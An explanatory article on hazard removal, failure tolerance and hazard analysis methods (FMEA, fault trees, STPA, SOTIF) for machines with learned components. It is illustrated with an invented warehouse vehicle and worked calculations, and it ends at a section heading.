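# Inherently safe design and failure tolerance for learned AI components

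## What do inherently safe design and failure tolerance mean?

Inherently safe design and failure tolerance are two ways to keep a machine from hurting people. Inherently safe design removes a hazard, as blunt plastic scissors do, so no protective device is needed to guard against it. Failure tolerance is a system's ability to avoid harm after a stated number of failures, as with a bicycle that has two separate brakes.

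Engineers developed both approaches for parts they could examine one at a time, such as valves, relays and pipes. Many newer machines also contain a part trained on data, such as a program that finds people in a camera image. Nobody can list in advance all the ways such a part may go wrong, and it is an open question how well either approach works for it.

### The basic terms

A **hazard** is a system state that, together with worst-case surroundings, leads to harm. For example, a gas hob left on and unlit is a hazard even before anyone strikes a match. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (MIL-STD-882E, 2012) similarly defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. Chemical engineers tend to mean something more permanent, such as the toxicity of chlorine, an example that process safety specialist Dennis Hendershot gives in CEP (2012). Careful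 operation does not make chlorine less toxic. This difference affects what counts as removing a hazard. A plant that could never release its chlorine would have removed the hazard under the first definition, but not in the chemical engineers' sense, because it would still hold a toxic material.

A **failure** is a component's not doing what the system requires of it. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire has failed. So has an oven thermostat that reads 180 degrees when the oven is at 240, since a wrong output is a failure too. The *Standard Specification for Failure Tolerance for Occupant Safety of Suborbital Vehicles* likewise counts both incorrect outputs and outputs that come at the wrong time. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft second edition of the general machine-safety standard ISO 12100, defines failure more narrowly, as a loss of the ability to perform as required.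 That suits a bearing that wears out. It suits a trained program less well, because a program that misses a crouching person may never have had the ability to find one. (The draft has a separate word, "fault", for an inability that can go back to a deficient specification or design.)

Hazards and failures can occur separately. A smoke alarm may be broken during a year with no fires, and a gas hob may fill a kitchen with gas even though every part of it works.

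A **safe state** is a condition in which the system can remain without causing harm. Many lawnmowers stop their blades when the user lets go of the handle, and a mower with stopped blades can be left that way indefinitely. Railway signalling similarly relies on a stopped train being safe. NASA requires that safety-critical software be able to put its system into a safe state, but some systems cannot reach one immediately. An airliner at cruising height cannot stop, so enough of its systems must keep working until it lands.

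**Must-work functions** cause harm if they are absent, and **must-not-work functions** cause harm if they occur at the wrong time. Inflating a car's airbag is both, since it must happen in a crash but not during normal driving. NASA's *Software Safety Analysis*, a guide for people who check spacecraft software, gives the example of solar panels, which must unfold in space but not during the ascent.

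If software acts when any one of several conditions holds, one bad reading can set off something that must not happen, but if it waits for all of them, one bad reading can block something that must happen. In one of NASA's examples, software cuts off the oxygen supply to a crew cabin when two of three smoke detectors indicate a fire for five cycles in a row. The oxygen supply is a must-work function, so a false alarm disables something the crew need. But they would have an hour and a half before lack of oxygen injured them, long enough to put on suits and restore the flow by hand. A real fire would leave them far less time, so the designers can accept some false alarms.

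### Removing the hazard

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, did the most to make the case for removing hazards rather than guarding against them. In 1977 he gave a lecture to the Society of Chemical Industry titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which appeared as a paper in 1978. The Chemical Engineer's profile *Trevor Kletz* traces the paper to the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in England.

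The immediate cause of the accident at Flixborough was a badly engineered bypass pipe. Murphy and Ackroyd (2024), in *Application of Inherent Safety Principles to Plant Design*, accept this but point to other features of the plant that made the release so destructive. The plant held a large stock of flammable material, the cyclohexane was above its atmospheric boiling point and so would vaporise quickly if it escaped, and the control room was close by. A better pipe would have prevented that particular accident, but a smaller stock would have made any leak less severe, including leaks from causes nobody had thought of.

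Kletz therefore asked whether plants needed such large quantities of dangerous material, whether a less dangerous material would do, and whether the process had to run at high temperature or pressure. Engineers already knew that these things mattered, but no single concept had connected them. The idea also differed from the usual practice of the time, which The Chemical Engineer's *Chemical Engineers Who Changed the World* (2012) describes as centred on safety devices. The paper is milder than its title. Kletz asked only that designers of new plants "make a low inventory one of our aims", where inventory means the quantity of material that a plant holds. In the past, designers had usually accepted whatever quantity the design called for. He did not want to ban large inventories, and he was sure that good design and operation could keep them under control where they were essential.

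Chemical engineers sort safety measures by how much they depend on something working at the right moment. In the scheme Hendershot sets out in CEP, an inherent measure changes the materials or conditions to eliminate or greatly reduce the hazard. A passive measure, such as a strong enclosure, reduces the likelihood or consequences of an accident without any device having to act. Active measures include alarms, automatic shutdowns and sprinklers, and procedural measures rely on rules and training. The categories can overlap, since a reactor vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction could count as inherent or passive. Hendershot thinks the label does not matter if the design is good.

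He also describes two limits to the approach. First, the dangerous property is sometimes the useful one. Gasoline has to burn, so no process for making it can remove its flammability. Second, a change that reduces one hazard usually alters others or creates new ones, so a design is inherently safer only with respect to particular hazards.

Standards for other industries turn the same preference into an order in which designers should consider safety measures. MIL-STD-882E lists five kinds of measure from most to least effective, and designers should move down the list only when the measures above are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. ISO 12100 has three steps: inherently safe design, then safeguarding (guards and protective devices), then information for use. The two lists match roughly as follows, with examples from a workshop that cleans metal parts with a flammable solvent.

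| MIL-STD-882E | ISO 12100 | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard through design selection | Inherently safe design | Clean with water and detergent |
| Reduce the risk through design alteration | Inherently safe design | Keep a small bottle of solvent on the bench in place of a drum |
| Add engineered features or devices | Safeguarding | Fit a fan that starts when a sensor detects vapour |
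| Provide warning devices | Information for use | Fit a vapour alarm |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Information for use | Put up no-smoking signs and issue gloves |

ISO uses "inherently safe design" for both of the first two rows, meaning any change to a machine's design or operating characteristics that eliminates a hazard or reduces its risk without a guard or protective device. The stricter sense covers only the first row, so it excludes the small bottle of solvent, which can still catch fire.

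The Department of Defense's probability scale also distinguishes the two. An accident that designers judge "improbable", generally less than one chance in a million, still carries a risk that somebody has to accept. A separate, lower level, "eliminated", is for cases where the hazard is no longer present. Training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move an accident to that level.

### Surviving the failure

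Where a hazard has to stay, engineers can try to keep failures from turning it into harm. Failure tolerance is the number of failures a system can have without causing harm. A system with no failure tolerance can cause harm after a single failure, a single-failure-tolerant system avoids harm after any one failure, and a two-failure-tolerant system avoids it after any two. According to NASA's *Single Failure Tolerance*, the agency requires spacecraft that carry people to have at least single failure tolerance against catastrophic events. Failure tolerance doesn't measure how likely failures are. A system that depends on one valve has no failure tolerance, even if that valve fails less often than a pair of cheaper ones would.

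The usual way to make a system tolerate more failures is redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job. Suppose three sensors measure a speed and read 1.9, 2.0 and 7.5 metres per second. Software that takes the middle value gets 2.0, and it would still get a sensible answer if any one of the sensors read too high or too low. If two sensors go wrong in the same direction, the middle value is wrong too. NASA recommends the middle-value method for tolerating one failure and adds that extra health checks on the sensors can sometimes bring the risk close to that of a system that tolerates two.

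Similar redundancy uses copies of the same thing, such as three identical sensors, while dissimilar redundancy uses different methods to do the same job. The Russian Soyuz capsule, for example, can fall back on a simpler ballistic re-entry if its main attitude control fails. The choice depends on which failures the designer expects. Copies protect well against a part that wears out or breaks at random, because the others will probably still be working. But they protect poorly against conditions the designer did not anticipate, because every copy meets the same conditions and may respond in the same wrong way.

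A **common-cause failure** occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate components fail together. This can happen even when the components have different designs. NASA gives the example of dissimilar backups whose power cables all run through one conduit, so a single cut would disable them all. Such links can be hard to see. In another NASA example, a spacecraft detects that its nose covering has separated when at least two of three wires break. The safety paperwork describes the wires as independent, but tracing the wiring shows that two of them pass through the same converter, where one failure could corrupt two of the three votes.

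Redundancy makes little sense for some parts. If the wall of a pressure vessel bursts, it can harm people nearby before a backup could take over. NASA therefore exempts pressure vessel walls and primary structure from the failure-tolerance rule, provided that the builders follow approved standards and margins that account for the missing tolerance. For example, a vessel that works at 10 bar and bursts only at 20 has a factor of safety of two. Controlled manufacture, inspection and testing give engineers reason to believe that the real vessel is as strong as they calculated. NASA calls this approach **design for minimum risk** and does not accept it as a sufficient control for software failures. Margin works for a steel wall because engineers can measure the load, the strength and the gap between them.

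### Learned components and an example vehicle

A **learned component** is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes several ways of training one. In supervised learning, developers label each example with the right answer, such as "pedestrian" for a photograph of one. A training program then adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels. The model can then classify new photographs. In reinforcement learning, the model learns a rule that turns what the machine observes into control actions, using trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

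An engineer can specify ordinary software in a sentence, such as "apply the brakes when the measured distance falls below 2 metres", and a tester can check the code against it. There is no comparable sentence for what a person looks like to a camera when that person may be crouching, carrying a box or half hidden by a pallet. Developers use labelled photographs instead. The labels give the right answer for those photographs, and the training process determines what the model does in all other cases. The training data are in effect the specification, so any gap in the data is also a gap in the specification. In reinforcement learning, the reward and the situations in which the model practised play the same role.

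Standards bodies have begun to notice this. The ISO draft lists the type of training data among the limits on a machine's use that a designer must determine before looking for hazards. AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence purchasing, lists a 2023 revision of MIL-STD-882E. According to the site, system safety work must now assess hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence.

An invented warehouse vehicle will serve as an example. It has a mass of 300 kg and a top speed of 2 m/s, about the pace of a slow jog, and it carries goods along aisles where people also walk. A learned camera system detects people and obstacles, and a learned speed controller decides how fast to go. The vehicle takes 0.5 s to react before its brakes act, and then slows at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance from top speed is the distance it covers while reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

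stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)
= 2 × 0.5 + 2² ÷ (2 × 2)
= 1 + 1 = 2 metres

The vehicle comes to rest 1.5 seconds after a person or obstacle appears, if the camera system detects it immediately. The main hazard is moving with less clear floor ahead than the vehicle needs to stop, which is 2 metres at top speed. The camera system fails if it reports an empty aisle where somebody is standing, and the speed controller fails if it commands 2 m/s towards a person one metre away. Braking for that person is a must-work function, and setting off while a worker is loading the vehicle is a must-not-work function. The safe state is standing still with the brakes on.

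One view is that engineers should surround learned components with limits that hold regardless of what the components output, so that nobody needs a list of their internal failures. The opposing view is that limits this strict leave few machines useful, while looser ones rely on sensors and models that can fail. On this view, the system must still be able to survive unforeseen failures.

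## How is hazard analysis done when one component is learned?

Engineers have to find hazards before they can remove or control them. They do this through hazard analysis, which also covers how a system could get into a hazardous state and works best while the design is still easy to change. In two long-established methods, failure modes and effects analysis and fault trees, engineers look for failures and trace how they lead to accidents. In a newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they examine the commands that pass between the parts of a system.

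### From the part to the consequence

In **failure modes and effects analysis** (FMEA), the analyst splits the system into components, lists the ways each one can fail (its failure modes), and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the analyst then scores each failure mode from 1 to 10 on the severity of its effect, its likelihood and the difficulty of detecting it. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, and the failure modes with the highest numbers get attention first.

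A worn pad in the warehouse vehicle's brakes might score 8 for severity, 4 for likelihood and only 2 for detection, because a mechanic can measure the pad. The product is 8 × 4 × 2 = 64. A slowly leaking seal might score 8, 2 and 7, for a product of 112. The seal ranks higher even though it fails less often, because the leak is harder to detect. The analyst can fill in such a table because earlier brakes have shown how brakes wear, leak and stick.

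The vehicle's camera system is harder to put in the table. It uses a neural network, a model made of a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. No single number detects a crouching person, so the analyst cannot go through the network piece by piece and ask how each might fail.

The analyst can still use guide words to list the ways the output might be wrong. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses five, adapted from a software method called SHARD: omission, commission, early, late and value. On the warehouse vehicle, the camera system could miss a person (omission), report a person who isn't there (commission), report a person too late (late), or put the person at the wrong distance (value). The speed controller could start the vehicle before a worker has finished loading (early).

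The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* presents FMEA as a natural fit for systems with learned components, because the analyst can always assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and then ask what would happen next. Listing the consequences of a model's mistake is no harder than listing those of a brake failure.

The cause and likelihood columns are hard to fill in for a learned component. "Misses a person" is one line in the table, but it covers a person who is crouching, a person behind a pallet and a person in a wheelchair, along with cases that nobody has thought of. The likelihood score is also misleading if it comes from the model's average accuracy. The same chapter describes an obstacle detector that is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. If an analyst entered "one in 10,000" as the likelihood, the figure would be roughly right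 for most people but far too low for a worker in a wheelchair.

FMEA also tends to be limited to one cause at a time, as *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out. Many accidents happen only when several things go wrong together, and engineers usually draw a fault tree for those.

### From the accident to its causes

A **fault tree** is a diagram that works back from an accident to its possible causes. The analyst writes the accident at the top, asks what would have to happen for it to occur, and joins the answers with "and" or "or". The analyst then asks the same question about each answer, stopping at events that need no further explanation, which are called basic events.

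*Planning for Mistakes* uses the doors of a driverless train as an example. The doors can trap a passenger if the camera model misses the passenger and the pressure sensor in the door also fails, or if an operator has switched off the safety systems. The fault tree therefore contains two routes to the accident. Engineers call the events along such a route a cut set, and a minimal cut set if removing any one event would prevent the accident. Fault trees are good at showing when a safeguard covers one route but not another. A second pressure sensor, for example, would lengthen the route through the sensors, since both pressure sensors would have to fail, but it would do nothing about the operator's override.

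In a fault tree for a steel axle, the analyst can trace a failure down to causes such as fatigue and corrosion and estimate how often each occurs. For a failure such as "the model misses the passenger", the analyst can speculate about causes but can rarely establish them, so the chapter recommends treating the model's failure as a basic event and not breaking it down further. The tree then shows what else must go wrong before somebody gets hurt, but not when the model will fail.

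Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, also extend the tree, in an analysis of a self-parking car that detects obstacles with a neural network. They put operating conditions such as rain, fog, sun angle, lighting and the car's speed at the bottom of the tree. They divide each condition into measurable bands (five for fog, based on visibility) and use simulation runs to adjust the limits. The result helps to define the car's **operational design domain**, the conditions in which it is designed to operate.

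This improves on a bare basic event because a car can measure the light level and slow down when it gets dark. But it covers only conditions that somebody thought to include and that the car can sense. A light meter in the warehouse would give no warning about a worker crouching behind a pallet in good light.

### Accidents in which every part worked

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection to starting from failures, which is that accidents can happen when no component has failed. The first of seven lessons for AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) is her conclusion that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers require, whereas safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings.

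The warehouse vehicle can illustrate the difference between reliability and safety. If it breaks down every morning and stands in the aisle with its brakes on, it is very unreliable, but it doesn't run anyone over. Now suppose that every component meets its requirements. The camera system detects every person in view, and the speed controller holds 2 m/s whenever the visible floor is clear. A worker steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead. The camera system reports the worker immediately, but the vehicle covers that metre in the 0.5 s before its brakes act. The designers had not required the vehicle to slow down near places where people can step out.

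*Safety-Driven Model-Based System Engineering Methodology Part I* (Herring, Owens and colleagues, 2007), a report Leveson co-wrote for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, therefore treats safety as a control problem. On this view, accidents happen when a system does not adequately control failures, outside disturbances and interactions between its parts. Every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of what it controls, which may be a single temperature for a thermostat or many variables for a spacecraft. Leveson argues that accidents often happen because the controller's model no longer matches reality. The warehouse vehicle's controller treated "no person in view" as "no person nearby", but a person by the rack could be nearby and out of view.

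A fatal crash in Florida in 2016 is a real example of the same thing. A Tesla in Autopilot mode did not brake for a lorry crossing the road ahead. A search for a broken part would have missed two problems found by the US accident investigators whom Dobbe quotes. The car's control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck crossing" its path, and the design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods.

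Stefanakos and colleagues found something similar in a prototype hospital robot, whose two arms hold patients with weak upper bodies in position for breast X-rays. Many of the hazards they identified came from bad timing, actions taken too early and people misreading the robot's state, rather than from component failures. They looked specifically for hazards in how people use the robot, so finding many is not surprising. The study shows that such hazards can be found at the design stage, but not how much of the harm from robots they account for.

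### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards that arise without a component failure, as well as those that component failures cause. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes the method's four steps, following the STPA handbook. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and looks for scenarios that could cause them.

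**Losses and hazards.** A loss is something that the people involved want to avoid. For the warehouse vehicle, the losses are injury to a person and damage to goods. The analyst then writes down the hazards that could lead to each loss, in terms that the designer can do something about. A designer cannot decide where workers will walk, but can decide how much clear floor the vehicle must have ahead of it. Two hazards will do here:

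- The vehicle is moving with less clear floor ahead than it needs to stop.
- The load is not stable on the deck.

Each hazard gives a constraint on the design. Herring and colleagues show this with an imaginary Mars lander. The accident is an uncontrolled descent that destroys the craft, and the hazard is contact with the surface at more than 100 newtons of force. One constraint is that the lander must come down at less than 10 m/s. To meet the constraints, the design includes thrusters to slow the descent, gas-filled balloons to cushion the landing, and a speed sensor to make sure the thrusters do not stop too early.

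The analyst next draws a diagram of the control structure, with commands going down and feedback coming up. On the warehouse vehicle, the speed controller sends commands to the motor and brakes, and the camera system and wheel sensors send information back. The staff who set routes and load the deck belong in the diagram too, since they also control what the vehicle does.

In this diagram a learned component is a box. The analyst asks what commands leave the box and what information enters it, without needing to know how the network works inside. That makes STPA easier to start than a method that needs a list of internal failures. The approach has a drawback when one learned component makes up almost the whole system, as in end-to-end driving, where it covers everything from camera images to steering and braking. *UniSTPA* (2025) objects that ordinary STPA treats such a system as a single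 black-box controller, and proposes several layers of control structure that cover development as well as operation. The warehouse vehicle is easier to analyse because its camera system and speed controller are separate, so engineers can check what passes between them.

An **unsafe control action** is a command that creates a hazard in a particular context when it is given, withheld, mistimed or held for the wrong duration. The analyst checks each command for all four possibilities. For the "brake" command, suppose the vehicle is travelling at 2 m/s and a person comes into view 3 metres ahead.

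If the vehicle never brakes, it reaches the person after 1.5 seconds at full speed.

If it brakes too late, a small delay makes a large difference. The vehicle needs 2 metres to stop, so it has 1 metre to spare, which it covers in 0.5 s. Suppose the command comes 0.8 s after the person appears:

distance covered before the command = 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 metres
distance covered while reacting = 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre
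distance left for braking = 3 − 1.6 − 1 = 0.4 metres
speed on reaching the person = √(2² − 2 × 2 × 0.4) ≈ 1.5 m/s

If the command comes 0.3 s past the deadline, the vehicle hits the person at about three quarters of its initial speed.

The vehicle may also hit the person if it brakes on time but releases the brakes too soon, for example because the person bends down and the camera system stops detecting them. After half a second of braking, the vehicle has slowed to 1 m/s and is 1.25 metres from the person. If it then rolls on at that speed, it reaches them 1.25 seconds later.

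Braking can itself be unsafe. An unsecured stack of boxes starts to tip forward when the vehicle slows faster than a certain rate, provided that the stack does not slide first. The rate depends on how deep the stack is from front to back and how high its centre of mass is. For a stack 0.3 metres deep with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the deck:

tipping rate = gravity × half the depth ÷ height of centre of mass
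= 9.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.6 m/s²

The vehicle brakes at 2 m/s², so the stack tips over. Braking at 1.5 m/s² would keep the stack upright, but it would increase the stopping distance from 2 metres to about 2.3, making the hazard to people worse.

The analyst can now turn each unsafe control action into a constraint, and ask what could enforce it.

| Unsafe control action | Constraint | How to meet it |
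|---|---|---|
| Brake withheld with a person ahead | The vehicle must brake before the clear floor falls below its stopping distance | Failure tolerance |
| Brake given when a hard stop would throw the load | The brakes must not slow the vehicle faster than the load can stand | Design limit |
| Brake given too late | The command must come while there is still floor to spare | Design limit for more time, failure tolerance for the command itself |
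| Brake released too soon | The brakes must stay on until the vehicle has stopped and the way is clear | Design limit while moving, failure tolerance for the decision to restart |

The constraint on the load is the easiest to meet by design. A fixed roof 1.2 metres above the deck would stop workers from building a tall stack. An evenly packed stack of the same depth would then have its centre of mass no higher than 0.6 metres, and would tip at about 2.4 m/s², which is more than the brakes produce. This works whatever the speed controller commands. (A stack with all the heavy boxes on top could still tip, so the designers might prefer to add a wall at the front of the deck.)

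A limit can also prevent some early releases of the brakes. Designers can build the brake circuit so that the speed controller cannot release the brakes while the wheels are turning. The circuit needs a working wheel sensor, but it does not need the camera system to keep detecting the person. Once the vehicle has stopped, the circuit no longer prevents release, so something else must determine whether the way is clear.

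A late brake command is harder to guard against. Lowering the top speed leaves more time for the command to arrive, but doesn't ensure that it will. A timer could apply the brakes when the camera system sends no report, but it wouldn't help if the system promptly sent a report that wrongly showed an empty aisle.

The withheld command is the hardest of the four. No design limit removes the need to notice a person and brake, except stopping the vehicle altogether or fencing people out of the aisles. If the camera system misses the person, something else has to detect them in time. Limits on a learned component's outputs can reduce how much depends on this backup detection, but they do not provide it.

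**Causal scenarios.** In the last step, the analyst asks why each unsafe control action might occur. The brake command could be missing because the camera system did not detect the person, because its report was lost, or because the speed controller received a correct report but did not issue the command. A correct command could also have no effect because the brakes have worn out. The analyst should also consider the people who built the system. In the case study by Rismani and colleagues, one unsafe control action was a team providing its requirements for filtering training data too late for the developers to use them.

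### How a learned component can contribute to a hazard

A list of causal scenarios for a learned component should include accurate outputs as well as wrong ones. Gupta (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components (Research Summary)*, explains a classification by Colin Smith, Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai that sorts cases by whether the output was accurate and whether the component was behaving as it had during training and validation (the checks developers run before release).

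An output can be accurate and expected and still lead to a hazard. Suppose a self-driving car steers by lane markings, and the markings for its own lane have disappeared. The car may follow the next set of markings accurately and end up in the wrong lane. An output can also be wrong in an expected way, as when a car misjudges its distance from the edge of the lane. Small errors may be harmless, but a large enough one takes the car out of its lane.

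An output can also be hazardous when it is accurate by the component's own standard but unexpected. By convention, two aircraft flying towards each other should both turn right. An automated pilot that learned only from experience might find that turning left usually avoids obstacles, but it could then collide with an aircraft whose human pilot follows the convention. The warehouse vehicle's speed controller could similarly learn that workers usually step aside, and then fail to brake for someone who hasn't heard the vehicle coming.

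The remaining combination is a kind of output error that never appeared in validation, such as a camera system mistaking a worker in a new reflective jacket for a patch of light.

Engineers can reduce expected problems with better training data, suitable penalties during training and more testing. Behaviour that did not appear during validation needs protection while the system is running, including ways to detect problems and recover from them. An analyst who finds a scenario where such behaviour could occur therefore has a reason to add failure tolerance, even without knowing exactly what the component will do.

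### ISO 21448 and harm without a breakdown

The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for harm that occurs although nothing has broken. Its subject is called the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller explains that a separate standard is useful because older standards address failures that could lead to a hazard. When a system uses machine learning, Zeller argues, engineers must also consider weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

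Hazard analysis for a learned component relies mainly on two concepts, functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. A functional insufficiency is a limit on what a component can do even when it works as built. A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes that limit and leads to a hazard. In the Florida crash, the insufficiency was that the car's system could not identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and the triggering condition was a lorry doing so.

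The warehouse vehicle falls outside a standard for road vehicles, but its designers could borrow the approach. Suppose the camera system has trouble with pale clothing against a bright background. This doesn't matter on most days, but one winter afternoon a worker in a white coat stands in front of an open loading door with the low sun behind it, and the system misses the worker. The system has failed in the broad sense that counts any wrong output, but a technician would find no fault in the camera, the network or the wiring. Once the designers know about the condition, they can fit a blind to the door or make the vehicle slow down near it.

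Such conditions are difficult to find before they hurt someone. According to *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), which examines STPA, the standard recommends searching for them systematically. STPA suits this search fairly well, since an analyst who asks why the brake command might be missing will soon be asking what the camera system has trouble detecting. Other researchers have adapted older methods. One approach included in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) combines fault trees with event trees, which work forward from an event to its possible outcomes. None of these methods can show that the list of triggering conditions is complete.

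### Does STPA find more?

Evidence on how the methods compare is limited, especially for learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) surveyed 31 papers on applying STPA to systems with machine learning because it was unclear how effective the extended versions of STPA were or how widely they would apply.

Rismani and colleagues provide one of the few direct comparisons of FMEA and STPA. They studied a text-to-image system, which is very different from a warehouse vehicle but has a learned model at its centre. They first ran workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who develop or evaluate such systems. They then applied each method to three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with other models in a product, and using the product to make a film storyboard. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented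 on drafts.

| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining models in a product | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The totals happen to be identical, but they don't show how the two methods compare. A failure mode and an unsafe control action are different things, the lists were not meant to be exhaustive, and the researchers chose which steps and commands to include. The same person also led both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other.

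Both STPA and FMEA revealed that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, a problem the researchers had not seen discussed before. STPA also revealed problems between teams, including the late filtering requirements. FMEA was especially thorough on the individual steps of a process. The researchers found the image model's architecture hard to break into components for FMEA or to draw as a control structure for STPA, so neither analysis examined the model's internals.

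Two comparisons on systems not described as learned had slightly different results. Sulaman and colleagues applied both methods to a car system that warns the driver of a collision and then brakes automatically, and got similar results. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees. STPA covered a larger number of different software safety requirements, but it took longer for analysts with little or no experience. Together these results support using STPA alongside the older methods, but they do not show that it can replace them.

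STPA also depends heavily on who does it. Rismani and colleagues warn that the results can change drastically with the scope the analyst chooses, and that false assumptions about the system will make the analysis incomplete. If the warehouse analyst leaves the loading staff out of the control structure, the analysis may miss the tall stack of boxes. Such omissions are hard to check for because the analysis is about accidents that have not happened yet. FMEA has the same weakness. Retraining a learned component adds another difficulty, because it can change the component's behaviour without changing the diagram. Herring and colleagues recommend recording the assumptions behind each design decision, so that engineers know to repeat the analysis when one of them stops being true.

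Another objection is that STPA gives no probabilities. The brake table doesn't show which of its four rows is most likely to lead to an injury, which a company that can afford only one extra sensor would want to know. Leveson answers that probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. Dobbe adds that training a model to make bad outputs less likely doesn't guarantee against them, and that a single number can hide many different dangerous situations.

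This answer is fairly persuasive for learned components, because the available failure rate is often an average that hides how often the component fails on wheelchair users. But designers who add a laser scanner in case the camera system misses a person still have to measure how often both will miss the same person. They can use STPA to identify this as the case to test, with people crouching, carrying boxes and standing in front of the loading door, but the rate has to come from the tests.

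## Can limiting a learned component's outputs remove a hazard?

A roof over the warehouse vehicle's deck stops workers from building a tall, unstable stack, whatever the speed controller commands. Designers can also limit the learned component's outputs so that even the worst one has little effect on what the machine does. They then need to know far less about the component, because they can assume it will always produce the most harmful output available and check whether anyone would get hurt.

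### A test for removal

A limit removes a hazard only if no sequence of permitted outputs, under the stated disturbances, can bring the hazard about. Suppose that the machine's next state depends on its present state, the component's output and any disturbance from outside:

next state = f(present state, output, disturbance)

The limit determines which outputs are possible, and the designers state which disturbances they have allowed for. The limit passes the test if no combination of these outputs and disturbances, however long it continues, can take the machine from any normal starting state into the hazardous state.

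This test gives an output that occurs once in a billion runs the same weight as one that occurs every second. That makes it well suited to learned components, whose rare outputs nobody can list. Testing a camera network on a million photographs gives information about those photographs and others like them. If the motor is geared too low to drive the vehicle faster than 0.3 m/s, however, that limit holds for every photograph, including those unlike any used in testing.

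The disturbances matter because no limit holds in all conditions. Suppose the slow vehicle is on a ramp that drops 1 metre in every 10, and a fault disconnects the motor from the wheels while the brakes are off. Gravity then speeds the vehicle up by about 1 m/s each second, and it reaches 2 m/s after rolling 2 metres. The claim that the vehicle cannot exceed 0.3 m/s therefore needs a condition, such as a flat floor.

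Machine-learning researchers often use "inherently safe design" differently. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to the design of the model itself, as one of three strategies alongside making models more accurate and robust and detecting their errors while they run. It also notes that deep neural networks lack a formal specification and can take an impractical amount of computation to prove correct. Output limits avoid both problems because the engineer only has to specify what the machine may do, which for the warehouse vehicle could be a single number.

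### From missing parts to lists of commands

The strongest limit is to leave out the part that could do the harm. A vehicle with no lifting gear cannot drop a pallet from a height, whatever command it receives. Giving the machine too little energy to hurt anyone is almost as strong. These measures don't have to act at the right moment, and they still work when the software crashes or developers retrain the model.

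A hardware stop lets the machine move but blocks it at a certain point. For example, a steel barrier could keep the vehicle half a metre from the warehouse wall, leaving room for a person to stand. The barrier has to be strong enough and stay in place. Engineers can address both requirements through safety margins and inspection, as they do for the wall of a pressure vessel.

A clamp is a circuit or software that reduces an excessive command to a permitted value. For example, one clamp could reduce a 2 m/s command from the speed controller to 0.3 m/s, and another could stop the commanded speed from rising by more than 0.5 m/s each second. Unlike the learned controller, a clamp can have a one-sentence specification that a tester can check. But it needs a working processor, and often a working wheel sensor, and the full hazard returns if either fails. In the strict sense, a clamp therefore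 controls the hazard without removing it, and may need failure tolerance of its own.

Designers can also restrict the component to a short list of actions, such as "stop", "creep forward", "turn left" and "turn right". With so few actions, a computer can check every short sequence of them. Four actions over ten steps give 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences from each starting position. However, the list does not restrict when the component can command each action. The vehicle is useless without "creep forward", but that command is hazardous when somebody is standing in the way.

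A list of allowed actions can still be a strong limit if every action on it is safe at any time. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) describes a monitoring system with 12,000 sensors that must be able to switch off a machine within 10 microseconds. A learned component tries to predict trouble and shut the machine down early, which saves on repairs and restarts. If it predicts wrongly, the owner loses operating time, but nobody gets hurt. In the paper's other example, a learned component fills in readings from unreliable sensors in an industrial process. The system can keep the estimates within bounds and ignore any that break preset rules.

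Doran and Reif do not test either arrangement, since their experiments are about recognising handwritten digits. Their reasoning is still sound if the rest of the system works. In both cases the learned component adds something useful to a system that would be safe without it. The speed controller on the warehouse vehicle is different, because the vehicle depends on it to slow down for people.

The choice of limit also depends on the kind of output the component produces. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, survey robots that use learned models and describe two arrangements. In one, a language model chooses among skills the robot already has, so designers can restrict it to a list. In the other, a vision-language-action policy turns images and instructions directly into robot actions. Its range of possible movements is too large to list, so designers have to rely more on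 clamping its outputs and on giving the robot a body with limited strength and speed.

### How much does a lower speed help?

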